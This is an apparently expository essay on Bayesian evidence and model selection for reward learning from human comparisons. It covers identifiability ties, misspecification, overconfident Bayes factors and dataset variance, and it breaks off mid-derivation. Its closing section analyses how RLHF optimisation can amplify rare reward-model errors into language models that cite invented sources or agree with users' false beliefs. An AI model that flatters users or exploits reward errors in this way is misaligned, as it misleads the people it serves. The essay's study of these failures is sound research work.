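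### Why the Bayes factor stays at 1

Let $f$ stand for a complete set of predictions: the probability of every possible choice in the kind of data a developer collects. Each parameter setting $\theta$ of model $k$ gives one such set, $f_k(\theta)$, and the likelihood depends on $\theta$ only through it. The prior on $\theta$ therefore implies a distribution $\mu_k$ over predictions, and

$$Z_k = \int L\big(D \mid f_k(\theta)\big)\,\pi_k(\theta)\,d\theta = \int L(D \mid f)\,d\mu_k(f)$$

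The right-hand side depends on the model only through $\mu_k$. If two models have the same $\mu$, their evidences are equal for every dataset $D$, however large, so their Bayes factor is exactly 1 and their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

The nested-sampling estimate would not be exactly 1. With 500 live points, as in the earlier example, sampling noise alone could easily make it 0.6 or 1.6.

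Two models can also allow the same predictions but give them different prior probabilities. Suppose one developer assumes that annotators have $\beta = 1$ and another assumes $\beta = 10$, and both give the length weight $w$ a normal prior with standard deviation 1. Either model can match any choice rate between 0 and 1, but their priors on $\beta w$ have standard deviations of 1 and 10, the two compared earlier. The Bayes factor for the first model is 5.3 after the original 20 comparisons. It is 5.5 after annotators choose the long answer in 75 of 100 comparisons, and it stays there as more choices arrive at the same rate. This limit is the ratio of the two prior densities at the best fit, $\beta w = 1.10$. If the second developer narrowed the prior on $w$ to a standard deviation of 0.1, the Bayes factor would be exactly 1.

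A developer who gave the two values of $\beta$ equal prior probability would end up 84% sure that $\beta$ is 1. That confidence comes from the assumption that reward weights are usually around 1, but the developer might mistakenly report that the data had measured the annotators' reliability.

### Parameters that cost nothing

The proof that the evidence ignores a parameter with no effect on the likelihood takes one line. If the likelihood depends on $\theta$ but not on an extra parameter $c$, then

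$$\iint L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,\pi(c \mid \theta)\,dc\,d\theta = \int L(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

because the prior on $c$ integrates to 1. A reward model with a separate constant for each of 10,000 prompts therefore has the same evidence as one without them. BIC, which counts parameters, would lower its log evidence by about 50,000 given 20,000 comparisons.

Equal evidence is therefore ambiguous. The data may constrain the extra parameters, which improve the fit only a little, or may contain no information about them. Trotta's earlier review, *Bayes in the sky* (2008), recommends calculating the Bayesian complexity to tell these cases apart. The complexity estimates how many parameters the data constrain. It is twice the gap between the log likelihood at the best estimate and its average over the posterior. Model 1 has a complexity of about 0.9 on the 20 comparisons, so the data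 mostly constrain its one parameter. If a larger model has the same evidence but higher complexity, Trotta prefers the smaller model. If the complexity is the same too, the data can't show whether the extra parameters are needed. *The Observational Status of Cosmic Inflation after Planck* (2015) uses this measure to count the unconstrained parameters in models of the early universe.

### A rational person and their mirror image

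So far the choice model has been fixed, apart from the value of $\beta$. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, let it vary completely. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and the planner $p$ is the process that turns reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Someone who watched the person forever would learn only their behaviour, $p(R)$.

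Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. A more troubling possibility is to reverse both parts. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R)$$

A commuter who likes the café and tends to choose what they like behaves exactly like one who dislikes it equally and tends to choose what they dislike. In the Boltzmann rule, the two differ in the signs of both $\beta$ and $r$, so the product $\beta r$ is the same. If the priors mirror each other too, the Bayes factor is 1. Watching the commuter in more environments doesn't help, because both pairs of $\beta$ and $r$ predict the same choices in all of them.

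A preference for simplicity can't reliably separate the rational commuter from the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function together, and the anti-rational pair adds only two minus signs. Even that small difference could matter. If the prior probability halves with every extra bit, ten bits for the minus signs would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the anti-rational commuter. But those odds depend on the programming language, and a language whose basic command was "choose the worst" would reverse them. Observed behaviour could never correct the mistake, because both commuters make the same choices.

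Simplicity also fails to rule out empty explanations. One combines a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Given a program that generates the person's behaviour, writing this pair takes only a few more lines. No other compatible pair can be much simpler, because it must also generate the behaviour.

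Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any reasonable account of a human is much more complex than these empty ones, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is a conjecture, but their main conclusion does not depend on it. Even if the shortest description of human behaviour did use a sensible planner and reward, the description using the empty pair would be only slightly longer, so the two would be nearly tied on simplicity.

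They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational, or which rewards are likely, that observation alone can't supply. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Reward learning routinely makes one such assumption by requiring $\beta$ to be positive.

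Given such an assumption, richer data can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. In the laboratory study described earlier, subjects were taught a known reward function, so an experimenter can observe the planner directly. An anti-rational subject would keep choosing the lowest-scoring options. Applying the result elsewhere requires assuming that the subjects wanted the points and that they plan the same way when pursuing their own goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that an earlier attempt to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

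### Which data break which ties?

| Tie | Data that can break it | Assumption required |
|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | Comparisons between answers to different prompts | People judge both on one scale |
| Reward scale against noise | Choices with a known bonus attached to one option | The bonus is worth the same each time |
| Potential shaping | Behaviour under a second discount factor | The reward stays the same |
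| Rational with $R$, anti-rational with $-R$ | Choices in a task with a known reward | People plan the same way elsewhere |

Varying the stakes works only if the developer adds a known amount to one of the rewards. Suppose annotators who choose the long answer 75% of the time split evenly once the short one carries a bonus of 20 cents. The long answer is then worth 20 cents more to them than the short one, and $\beta$ is $1.10/20 = 0.055$ with reward measured in cents. Doubling both rewards would only double $\beta r$, and the data would still determine only the product. The bonus doesn't rule out the mirror image unless the developer assumes that annotators want the money.

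A second discount factor separates the commuter's two rewards. In an experiment, the discount factor can be the probability that a game continues after each step, so the experimenter can lower it from 0.9 to 0.5. The café route is then still worth 3 under Reward A, but 7 under Reward B. The predicted share of café stops stays at 73% for A and rises to 99.3% for B. If the player stopped at the café in 7 of 10 games, the Bayes factor for A over B would be about 7,600.

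Asking people to compare single steps can also separate the reward functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that, with $\beta$ known and unlimited data, comparisons between all possible fragments of behaviour determine the reward for every step that can occur. The step from home to the café earns 1 point more than the drive to the office under A and 10 points more under B. But people have to judge each step by its own reward and ignore where it leads.

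Changing the environment is a less reliable way to separate A and B. Suppose a diversion sends anyone who sets out for the café straight to the office. If the reward depends only on setting out, it is still 3 under A and 12 under B, so their predictions now differ. If it also depends on where the person arrives, the potential at the café drops out and A and B again predict the same choices, by Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem.

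For rewards that depend only on state and action, Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether two environments differ enough. Let two experts share a reward but act with discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ in environments with transition matrices $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ for each action $a$. Stack the blocks

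$$\big(\,I - \gamma_1 T^1_a \quad I - \gamma_2 T^2_a\,\big)$$

for all the actions. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The unknowns are the two experts' value functions, with $|\mathcal{S}|$ numbers each, and this rank means that behaviour determines everything except the constant. Small errors in estimated transition matrices can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues derive a separate condition for approximate ones.

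Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can make the reward identifiable if part of the state changes independently of what anyone does. For example, we can't tell from behaviour whether people like rain, because no action brings more or less of it. Restricting the reward to a few chosen features makes identification easier, but the true reward may not fit the restriction.

Experimenters can learn more about the reward if they can design the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that experimenters who can freely choose the dynamics can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, and that the number of experiments they need grows only logarithmically. If they must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

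### Acting when ties remain

Many ties do not affect the decision. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that shaping a reward never changes the difference in value between two courses of action, provided that the environment and the discount factor stay fixed. For example, the café route is worth 1 more than the direct one under both A and B.

Rewards that predict the same choices in one environment can predict different choices in another, which is dangerous when a developer learns a reward in one and uses it in the other. Suppose a train is equally likely to be on time or late. A reward of 2 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late predicts the same behaviour as the reverse, because both average 1. If the railway becomes punctual, taking the train is worth 2 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more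 generally that, when rewards depend on the outcome, a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly can assign any value to actions whose outcome probabilities have changed.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose planning for the worst case. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits the feedback, and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the decision $x$ whose largest loss over the whole set $\mathcal{R}$ is smallest:

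$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

The remaining loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for that decision. If the loss is too high, the developer needs more feedback before acting.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how strongly a person prefers one course of action to another. It finds the smallest and largest preference among all reward functions that fit the person's feedback, and reports the midpoint. In the demonstration, a simulated person, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and the algorithm estimates how much she prefers always steering right along a road to always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, the possible values ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint was 0.20 and the true value was 0.39. The midpoint can't be wrong by more than 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward function that fits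 the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which direction Alice preferred.

This approach avoids putting a prior on the tied rewards, but it still needs limits on their size. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to between 0 and 1. Without a limit, a reward that fits Alice's stated preferences would often still fit them after being multiplied by a large number, and the worst case would have no bound.

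Worst-case planning also does little when the commuter could be either rational or anti-rational. If an assistant doesn't know which, choosing the café for them is either 1 point better than the office or 1 point worse. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 0.5, and no other policy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for any policy, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible. In the commuter's case, assuming that $\beta$ is positive reduces the loss to zero.

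## Which model does the evidence favour when every candidate is wrong?

Comparisons can separate reward models that predict different choices, even if every model is wrong. With enough data, the evidence favours the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. With less data, it can strongly favour a worse candidate, and calculating the evidence more precisely doesn't reveal the mistake.

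### Why the closest model wins in the end

Take two reward models with no free parameters. Every comparison adds one term to the log Bayes factor: the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models gave to the annotator's choice. As comparisons accumulate, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under the true process $g$, which is a difference in KL divergence:

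$$\mathbb{E}_g\left[\ln \frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_2) - \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_1) = D_2 - D_1$$

Models with free parameters behave almost the same way. The posterior gathers around the best-fitting parameter, so $D_k$ becomes the KL divergence at that setting. Each well-determined parameter also costs about $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$, as in BIC:

$$\ln B_{12} \approx n\,(D_2 - D_1) - \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}\ln n$$

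Random variation in the data adds an error of order $\sqrt{n}$. The first term eventually outgrows everything else, unless $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal.

In the earlier example, where annotators preferred long answers 90% of the time for technical questions and 60% for casual ones, Model 1's log loss is 0.131 nats lower per comparison than the coin toss's. Over 100 comparisons, the difference is 13.1 nats. Fitting the weight reduces this by about 2.2, to 10.9, which is the logarithm of the Bayes factor of 52,000 given earlier. Another 100 comparisons would add about 13 to the logarithm.

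Rossell and Rubio (2021), in *Additive Bayesian Variable Selection under Censoring and Misspecification*, prove a result of this kind that covers logistic regression, and therefore linear Bradley–Terry rewards. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed process and that the fitted parameters converge to a single best-fitting value. At that value, the expected log-likelihood must curve downwards in every direction, and the prior must be continuous and positive. Neural networks break the curvature condition, but in Watanabe's formula this changes only the smaller terms. A prior that rules out the best-fitting value matters more, because the model is then compared at the best value its prior allows.

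### What "closest" measures

KL divergence measures the error in predicted choice probabilities, not in the reward function or in the ranking of answers. Suppose annotators choose the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time. One reward model scores the accurate answer 6.9 points higher and so predicts that annotators will choose it 99.9% of the time. A second model scores the inaccurate answer slightly higher and predicts that annotators will choose the accurate one 40% of the time. If annotators choose the accurate answer in 16 of 20 comparisons, the Bayes factor favours the second model by about 57,000 to 1, even though the first has a ranking accuracy of 80% and the second only 20%.

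The overconfident model loses because the log loss for a choice grows without limit as the predicted probability of that choice approaches zero. If the model's reward scale were a free parameter, it would fit perfectly and the winner's lead could shrink to 1.39 points.

A free scale can cause a different problem. Jewson warns that the best-fitting parameter is sensitive to outliers and to the tails of the assumed distribution. Suppose half of all pairs differ by one point of true reward and half by ten. Annotators follow Bradley–Terry, except that they click at random 4% of the time. A developer whose model omits the random clicks fits a single weight that multiplies the true reward difference. The correct weight is 1, but the best-fitting weight is 0.47. Random clicks make annotators choose the much worse answer about 2% of the time, and a weight of 1 would give each of those choices a probability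 of only 0.00005. The smaller weight gives them a higher probability, but it predicts that annotators will choose the better answer in 61% of the close pairs, when the true rate is 72%.

The best-fitting parameter also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If four-fifths of the questions were technical instead of half, Model 1's best-fitting rate would rise from 75% to 84%, even with everyone's preferences unchanged. The ranking of two models can also change with the mix of pairs, because each $D_k$ is an average over the pairs in the dataset.

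### What happens in a tie

Biologists often find that the posterior probability of an evolutionary tree is close to 100%, even when different analyses of the same data support conflicting trees. To find out why, Yang and Zhu (2018) studied what happens when two models are equally close to the truth. They found three possible behaviours, named in their title, *The good, the bad, and the ugly*. All three can occur with annotators who are evenly split between long and short answers.

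In the good case, the posterior probability settles at a sensible value between 0 and 1. Suppose the true choice rate is 50%. One model allows any rate between 40% and 60%, another allows any rate at all, and both have uniform priors. As comparisons accumulate, the probability of the narrower model approaches 5/6, because its prior density at the true rate is five times higher.

The posterior probability never settles when the models make identical predictions at their best-fitting parameters but approach those predictions from different sides. For example, if one model requires a positive weight on length and the other a negative weight, the best fit for both is a weight of zero. The posterior probability is then distributed roughly uniformly between 0 and 1 across datasets, so one of the models gets more than 99% in about 2% of them. Yang and Zhu consider this less serious in theory, because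 anyone who inspects the fitted weights will see that both are almost zero.

Underestimating the noise makes the evidence more likely to strongly favour one of two equally wrong models. Yang and Zhu give a formula for the distribution of the posterior probability in a similar problem, where the measurements are normally distributed and the models disagree about the sign of a bias that is really zero. By this formula, if both models assume a standard deviation one third of the true value, one of them gets more than 99% of the posterior probability in 44% of large datasets.

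The ugly behaviour occurs when the models are equally wrong and make different predictions. Suppose one reward model predicts that annotators choose the long answer 40% of the time, and the other predicts 60%. Neither has any free parameters. If annotators choose the long answer $x$ times in $n$ comparisons, the log Bayes factor for the 60% model is

$$\ln B = (2x - n)\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405\,(2x-n)$$

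If people choose option A over option B 50% of the time, a model that predicts 60% and a model that predicts 40% are equally wrong. Each independent choice moves the log evidence ratio between them up or down by 0.405 with equal probability, so the ratio follows a random walk with no tendency to return to zero. With equal prior probabilities, 506 choices of A out of 1,000 are enough to give the 60% model a posterior probability above 99%. Both models stay between 1% and 99% only if the count is from 495 to 505.

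| Comparisons | Datasets in which the posterior probability is between 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

With a million comparisons, a developer would almost certainly end up nearly sure of one of the two models, with each equally likely to be favoured.

### Overconfident before it is reliable

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties behave similarly until the dataset is large. Yang and Zhu changed the first model's prediction from 40% to 42%, which makes it slightly less wrong than the 60% model. With 1,000 comparisons, the 60% model still gets a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. This happens in more than 1% of datasets at every size from 36 to 11,611 comparisons and is most common at around 600.

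The better model gains an average of only 0.0074 nats per comparison, or 7.4 nats over 1,000 comparisons. Across datasets of this size, the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of 11.5. The average grows in proportion to $n$ and the standard deviation in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the evidence will reliably favour the better model once $n is large enough, but the developer may not have enough annotators to collect that many comparisons.

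The gap in KL divergence alone therefore doesn't determine how much data is enough. Yang and Zhu point out that the problem disappears when both models are wrong in the same direction, for example when they predict 40% and 42%. That pair has the same gap as 42% and 60%, but its log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of only 1.3 at 1,000 comparisons, because the models make nearly the same predictions.

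| Predictions (better model first) | True rate | Average log Bayes factor at 1,000 comparisons | Standard deviation | Comparisons needed for the average to reach three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 50% | 75% | 131 | 15.0 | 120 |
| 42% and 40% | 50% | 7.4 | 1.3 | 280 |
| 42% and 60% | 50% | 7.4 | 11.5 | 21,500 |
| 40% and 60% (tied) | 50% | 0 | 12.8 | Never |

More data can at first make strong support for a wrong tree more common. In one of Yang and Zhu's simulations, the candidates included the true tree, but all of them used an oversimplified model of how DNA changes. A wrong tree got more than 99% posterior probability in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 DNA sites and in 16.6% of datasets with 10,000.

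### Is this a fault in the method?

One defence, which Yang and Zhu mention, is to blame the user for leaving the true model off the list. Suppose the evenly split annotators choose the long answer 516 times out of 1,000, an ordinary result. The Bayes factor is then about 430,000 in favour of the 60% model. That is the right conclusion for someone who knows that the true rate is either 40% or 60%, because 516 is even more surprising under 40% than under 60%. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that one of those two rates is true, when the actual rate is 50%.

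Adding a third model that predicts 50% fixes the example, because it would beat the 60% model by about 1.1 million to one on the same data. Jenkins and Peacock (2011), in *The power of Bayesian evidence in astronomy*, reach the same conclusion from simulated spectra, where leaving out plausible models produced "bogus levels of certainty". But developers can add a missing model only if they can think of it. Yang and Zhu also argue that a method of inference shouldn't be extremely sensitive to the assumed model.

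The evidence can also show that both candidates are poor, which a Bayes factor alone can't do. *On The Distribution of Bayesian Evidences* (Keeley and Shafieloo, 2021) proposes simulating many datasets from a model, calculating the model's evidence for each, and checking whether its evidence for the real data falls within that range. When the 60% model generates the data, its log evidence averages −673 with a standard deviation of 6.3. For the 516 choices, its log evidence is −707, more than five standard deviations below that average, and the 40% model does worse still.

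This check detects only errors that affect the evidence. Model 1's log evidence depends on the total number of long answers, not on which questions they came from, so the check would miss the difference between technical and casual questions.

### A small error bar on an unstable result

The error that nested sampling programs report for the log evidence describes how much the answer would vary between runs on the same data. It doesn't include the variation from new data, so it isn't the full uncertainty of the comparison.

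In the tied example, each comparison contributes ±0.405 to the log Bayes factor, so over 1,000 comparisons its standard deviation between datasets is

$$0.405 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 12.8$$

These two models have no parameters to average over, so their evidences are exact and the numerical error is zero. For a similar model with a few free weights, an information $H$ of 5 nats and 500 live points would give a numerical error of $\sqrt{5/500} = 0.1$. The variation between datasets, 12.8, is more than 100 times larger. Using more live points would reduce only the numerical error.

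Variation between datasets matters in the original 20 comparisons too. If the true rate is 75%, the Bayes factor would favour indifference in about 21% of repeat experiments and give "strong" evidence for a length preference in about 23%. The nested sampling error with 100 live points was only 0.10.

Jenkins and Peacock call the Bayes factor a noisy statistic and argue that calculating it to better than a factor of two is pointless. An error of that size changes the log Bayes factor by up to 0.7, which is negligible next to 12.8. The advice is less suitable for similar models, such as the 40% and 42% pair, where the standard deviation is 1.3.

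A fixed threshold for the Bayes factor doesn't always lead to the right decision. In one example, there are eight measurements with a noise of 1. The simpler model sets the effect to zero, and the other draws it from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 148 to 1 wrongly rejects the simpler model once in 5,000 trials, but it detects a real effect only about once in five. The true model is always one of the candidates here, so misspecification isn't the only reason Bayes factors can be unreliable guides to a decision.

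Studies in cosmology have found the same instability. *When tension is just a fluctuation* (Joachimi, Köhlinger and colleagues, 2021) found that noise in realistic data changes the log Bayes factor by about 1, and by more when the models disagree more strongly. *An empirical approach to model selection* (2022) found considerable scatter between simulated datasets and recommended a statistic based on best fits instead, but it used a fast approximation for the noisy datasets, which may have caused some of the scatter.

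Some Bayesians reject the idea of repeating the experiment. *Extreme data compression for Bayesian model comparison* (2023) sets out their view that inference rests on the one dataset that exists, not on what other datasets might have shown. This view is consistent if one of the candidates is true, because the posterior probability then already accounts for the uncertainty. It is less convincing when every candidate is wrong, because the 99% is then not the probability that any of them is true. A developer who plans to collect more labels also has a practical reason to ask whether the new labels would reverse the result.

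The same work notes that two evidences can each vary widely while their ratio stays stable. In the 40% and 42% example, the log evidences have standard deviations of 6.4 and 5.1 at 1,000 comparisons, but they rise and fall together, so the standard deviation of their difference is only 1.3. A check for stability should therefore measure the variation in the Bayes factor rather than in each model's evidence.

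For fixed reward models, a developer can use a single dataset to estimate the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor across datasets, by multiplying the standard deviation of the per-comparison log ratios by $\sqrt{n}$. With 516 long answers out of 1,000, the log Bayes factor is 13.0 and its estimated standard deviation is 12.8, so a reversal in new data would not be surprising. A bootstrap, which imitates new datasets by drawing comparisons at random from the existing ones with repeats allowed, suggests the same. About 84% of bootstrap datasets would favour the 60% model, although its posterior probability is 99.9998%.

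### What makes the Bayes factor vary

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, derive exact formulas for linear regression. In reward learning, these would apply if annotators gave numerical ratings and two models predicted the ratings from different features. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance that both models assume, and $\sigma_*^2$ the true one. The average log Bayes factor over datasets is

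$$\mathbb{E}[\ln B_{12}] = \frac{\mathrm{KL}_2 - \mathrm{KL}_1}{2-\kappa} + \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}\left(\ln(1-\kappa) + \kappa\,\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_k$ is model $k$'s divergence over the whole dataset, $p_k$ is its number of weights, and $\kappa$ describes the prior and is close to 1 when the prior is wide. The first term favours the model closer to the truth, and the second normally penalises extra weights. At $\kappa = 0.999$ and with the correct noise level, the second term lowers the log evidence by about 3 nats per extra weight. If the true noise variance is more than about seven times the assumed one, useless weights raise the evidence on average.

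The variance over datasets is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\ln B_{12}] = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\|\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2\|^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2 \|H_1 - H_2\|_F^2$$

The vectors $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ contain the two models' best approximations to the true average ratings, so $\|\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2\|^2$ is the sum of their squared differences. If the approximations differ by 0.2 noise standard deviations on each of 1,000 ratings, this term contributes 40, and it keeps growing as ratings accumulate.

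The matrix $H_k$ turns the observed ratings into model $k$'s fitted ratings, and $\|H_1 - H_2\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the two models' matrices. Oelrich and colleagues prove that this sum measures the flexibility the models do not share. Two models with 20 unrelated features each have about 40 unshared degrees of freedom, which contribute 20 to the variance. If they share 18 of their features, the contribution drops to 2.

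The ratio $\sigma_*^2/\sigma^2$ multiplies both terms, and it is greater than 1 when the models underestimate the noise. If each model has 20 unrelated features and the correct noise level, the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor is $\sqrt{40 + 20} = 7.7$. If the true noise variance is twice the assumed one, the terms become 80 and 80, and the standard deviation is 12.6.

The variance doesn't include either model's distance from the truth, but that distance limits how far apart the models can be. Two models close to the truth must be close to each other, while two very wrong models can be wrong in opposite ways. Oelrich and colleagues therefore expect the most trouble when comparing a few very different models. Comparing many overlapping models, such as those that use subsets of the same features, is safer.

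A similar formula holds for pairwise choices. For two fixed Bradley–Terry reward models, let $\Delta_{ki}$ be the reward difference that model $k$ assigns to pair $i$, and $g_i$ the true probability that the annotator chooses the first answer. If the choices are independent, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[\ln B_{12}] = \sum_i g_i(1-g_i)\,(\Delta_{1i} - \Delta_{2i})^2$$

The variance is largest when the models disagree strongly about pairs on which annotators are evenly divided. In the tied example, the reward differences are −0.405 and 0.405, which again gives the standard deviation of 12.8.

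When noise is underestimated, the cause is usually dependence between choices. Suppose 100 annotators each make 10 of the 1,000 choices, and two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the total count is 2.8 times what it would be if the choices were independent, and the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor rises from 12.8 to 21.5. A reward model that treats all the choices as independent overstates how much information the data contain.

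### Two published comparisons

Oelrich and colleagues tested how stable the results were in two well-known applications. The first was the Smets–Wouters model, the usual starting point for the economic models that central banks use. The original study compared a base version with eight variants that fix certain parameters. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99, but the study continued its analysis with the base version. Oelrich and colleagues then created 1,000 bootstrap datasets, resampling blocks of consecutive observations to preserve the patterns over time. A model had a posterior probability above 0.99 in only 35% of these datasets, and five different models reached that level in at least one dataset.

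The large variation is surprising because these models look similar. Oelrich and colleagues suggest that it comes from predicting seven economic series at once. In the formula for several outcomes, a disagreement between the models counts for more if it concerns a combination of series whose noise they underestimate. So even models that differ in one parameter can have an unstable Bayes factor.

The second application used brain scans of 25 people to test which of three regions first receives the sound of speech. The posterior probability for one region, the left posterior temporal sulcus, rounded to 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the participants 10,000 times, most datasets gave very strong evidence for that region over a second one, but a substantial number gave very strong evidence for the second. Few fell in between, so a single analysis would nearly always have looked decisive,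 whichever region it favoured.

Bootstrap datasets only approximate new data, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But they show that a probability near 1 can depend heavily on which participants or years are in the sample.

### Where selection remains reliable

Rossell and Rubio prove a more encouraging result for choosing features. Under their conditions, the posterior probability of the smallest model that achieves the highest expected log-likelihood approaches 1, even when the whole family is misspecified. For a reward function, the evidence therefore eventually favours the model with every feature that improves the predictions and no others.

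As data accumulate, the evidence rules out a model that lacks a useful feature much faster than one with a useless extra feature. With standard priors, the Bayes factor against one useless extra feature grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$, and misspecification doesn't change that rate. The Bayes factor against a model that lacks a useful feature grows exponentially in $n$, at a rate set by the gap in expected log-likelihood. Misspecification usually narrows this gap, so its main effect is that useful features take longer to detect.

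This is consistent with Yang and Zhu's results. When two models fit equally well and one contains the other, the smaller one wins because of the penalty for extra parameters. The 40% and 60% models have the same number of parameters and neither contains the other, so the penalty doesn't favour either. Feature selection also compares models that share most of their flexibility, which keeps the variance low. Outside Rossell and Rubio's conditions, the guarantee can fail, as Grünwald and van Ommen showed for a linear regression whose noise level varied between data points.

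Even when selection is consistent, a selected feature may not be something people value. If annotators care about accuracy, and accurate answers tend to have more citations, selection will keep citation count in a reward model that has no measure of accuracy. Selection can also drop a feature that people do care about. Suppose half the questions are technical and half are casual, and annotators prefer the long answer 60% of the time for technical questions and 40% for casual ones. The best-fitting weight on length is then zero. If the long answer wins exactly half of 10,000 comparisons, the evidence favours indifference over Model 1 by about 80 to 1, although length affects choices on every question. A model that let the weight depend on the kind of question would beat indifference by nearly 200 nats.

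*Bayesian Variable Selection with the Quasi-Posterior* (2026) shows that features can be selected without a full probability model, using only formulas for the mean and variance of the outcome. If both formulas are right, the quasi-posterior behaves in large samples like an ordinary posterior with a correct likelihood. In simulations with misspecified models, it selected features more accurately. This could help when annotators' choices vary more than the Bradley–Terry model allows. It wouldn't recover the lost length preference, because the formula for the mean is wrong in that case.

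## Is the reward model that best predicts choices the right one to optimise?

With enough comparisons, the evidence favours the candidate that best predicts people's choices, averaged over the pairs the developer collected. But training uses that candidate to push the language model towards high-scoring answers, and the model may then produce answers that hardly appeared in the data.

### Rare errors that optimisation makes common

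Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons. In 9,990 ordinary pairs, annotators compare a careful answer with a careless one and choose the careful one 75% of the time. In the other 10, they compare a careful answer with one that cites an invented source, and choose the one with the invented source 10% of the time. Reward model A predicts the correct 75% for the ordinary pairs but gives the answer with the invented source a 90% chance of being chosen. Reward model B correctly gives that answer a 10% chance but predicts 70% for the ordinary pairs.

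Model A loses about 1.76 nats on each of the 10 unusual pairs, or 18 nats in total. Model B loses only 0.006 nats on each ordinary pair, but there are so many ordinary pairs that its total loss is 62 nats. On average, A's log evidence is therefore 44 nats higher than B's, a Bayes factor above $10^{19}$ in favour of A.

Suppose the developer then uses the winner for best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If one answer in 1,000 cites an invented source, model A picks such an answer 1.6% of the time with $N = 16$ and 63% with $N = 1{,}000$. Model B would almost never pick one.

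Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula for this effect in RLHF. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model $\pi_0$. The ideal result multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ by a factor proportional to $e^{k r(y)}$, where $k$ is the strength of optimisation. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some property, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 otherwise. Training then changes the frequency of that property by

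$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\, e^{k r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{k r}\big]}$$

Only average rewards matter when $k$ is small, but a few very high scores can dominate when it is large. Suppose half of the original answers correct the user and all score 1. The other half agree with the user, and nine in ten of those score 0 while the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the lower average reward, 0.5, so weak optimisation makes it rarer. Above $k \approx 0.3$ agreement is more common than it was originally, and at $k = 1$ the language model agrees with the user 85% of the time. The evidence depends on how well the reward model predicts choices between typical pairs of answers, so an error confined to the highest scores has little effect on it.

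### One score for people who disagree

Bradley–Terry assigns each answer a single score, so it can't reproduce every pattern of disagreement. Suppose a medical question has a blunt, a hedged and an evasive answer. From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank them blunt, hedged, evasive, and the other 40% rank them hedged, evasive, blunt. No set of scores can reproduce the resulting win rates, in which the blunt answer beats each of the others 60% of the time and the hedged answer always beats the evasive one.

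With unlimited data and a free score for every answer, the best-fitting reward $r$ satisfies the following equation for each answer $y$:

$$\sum_z q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z q(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

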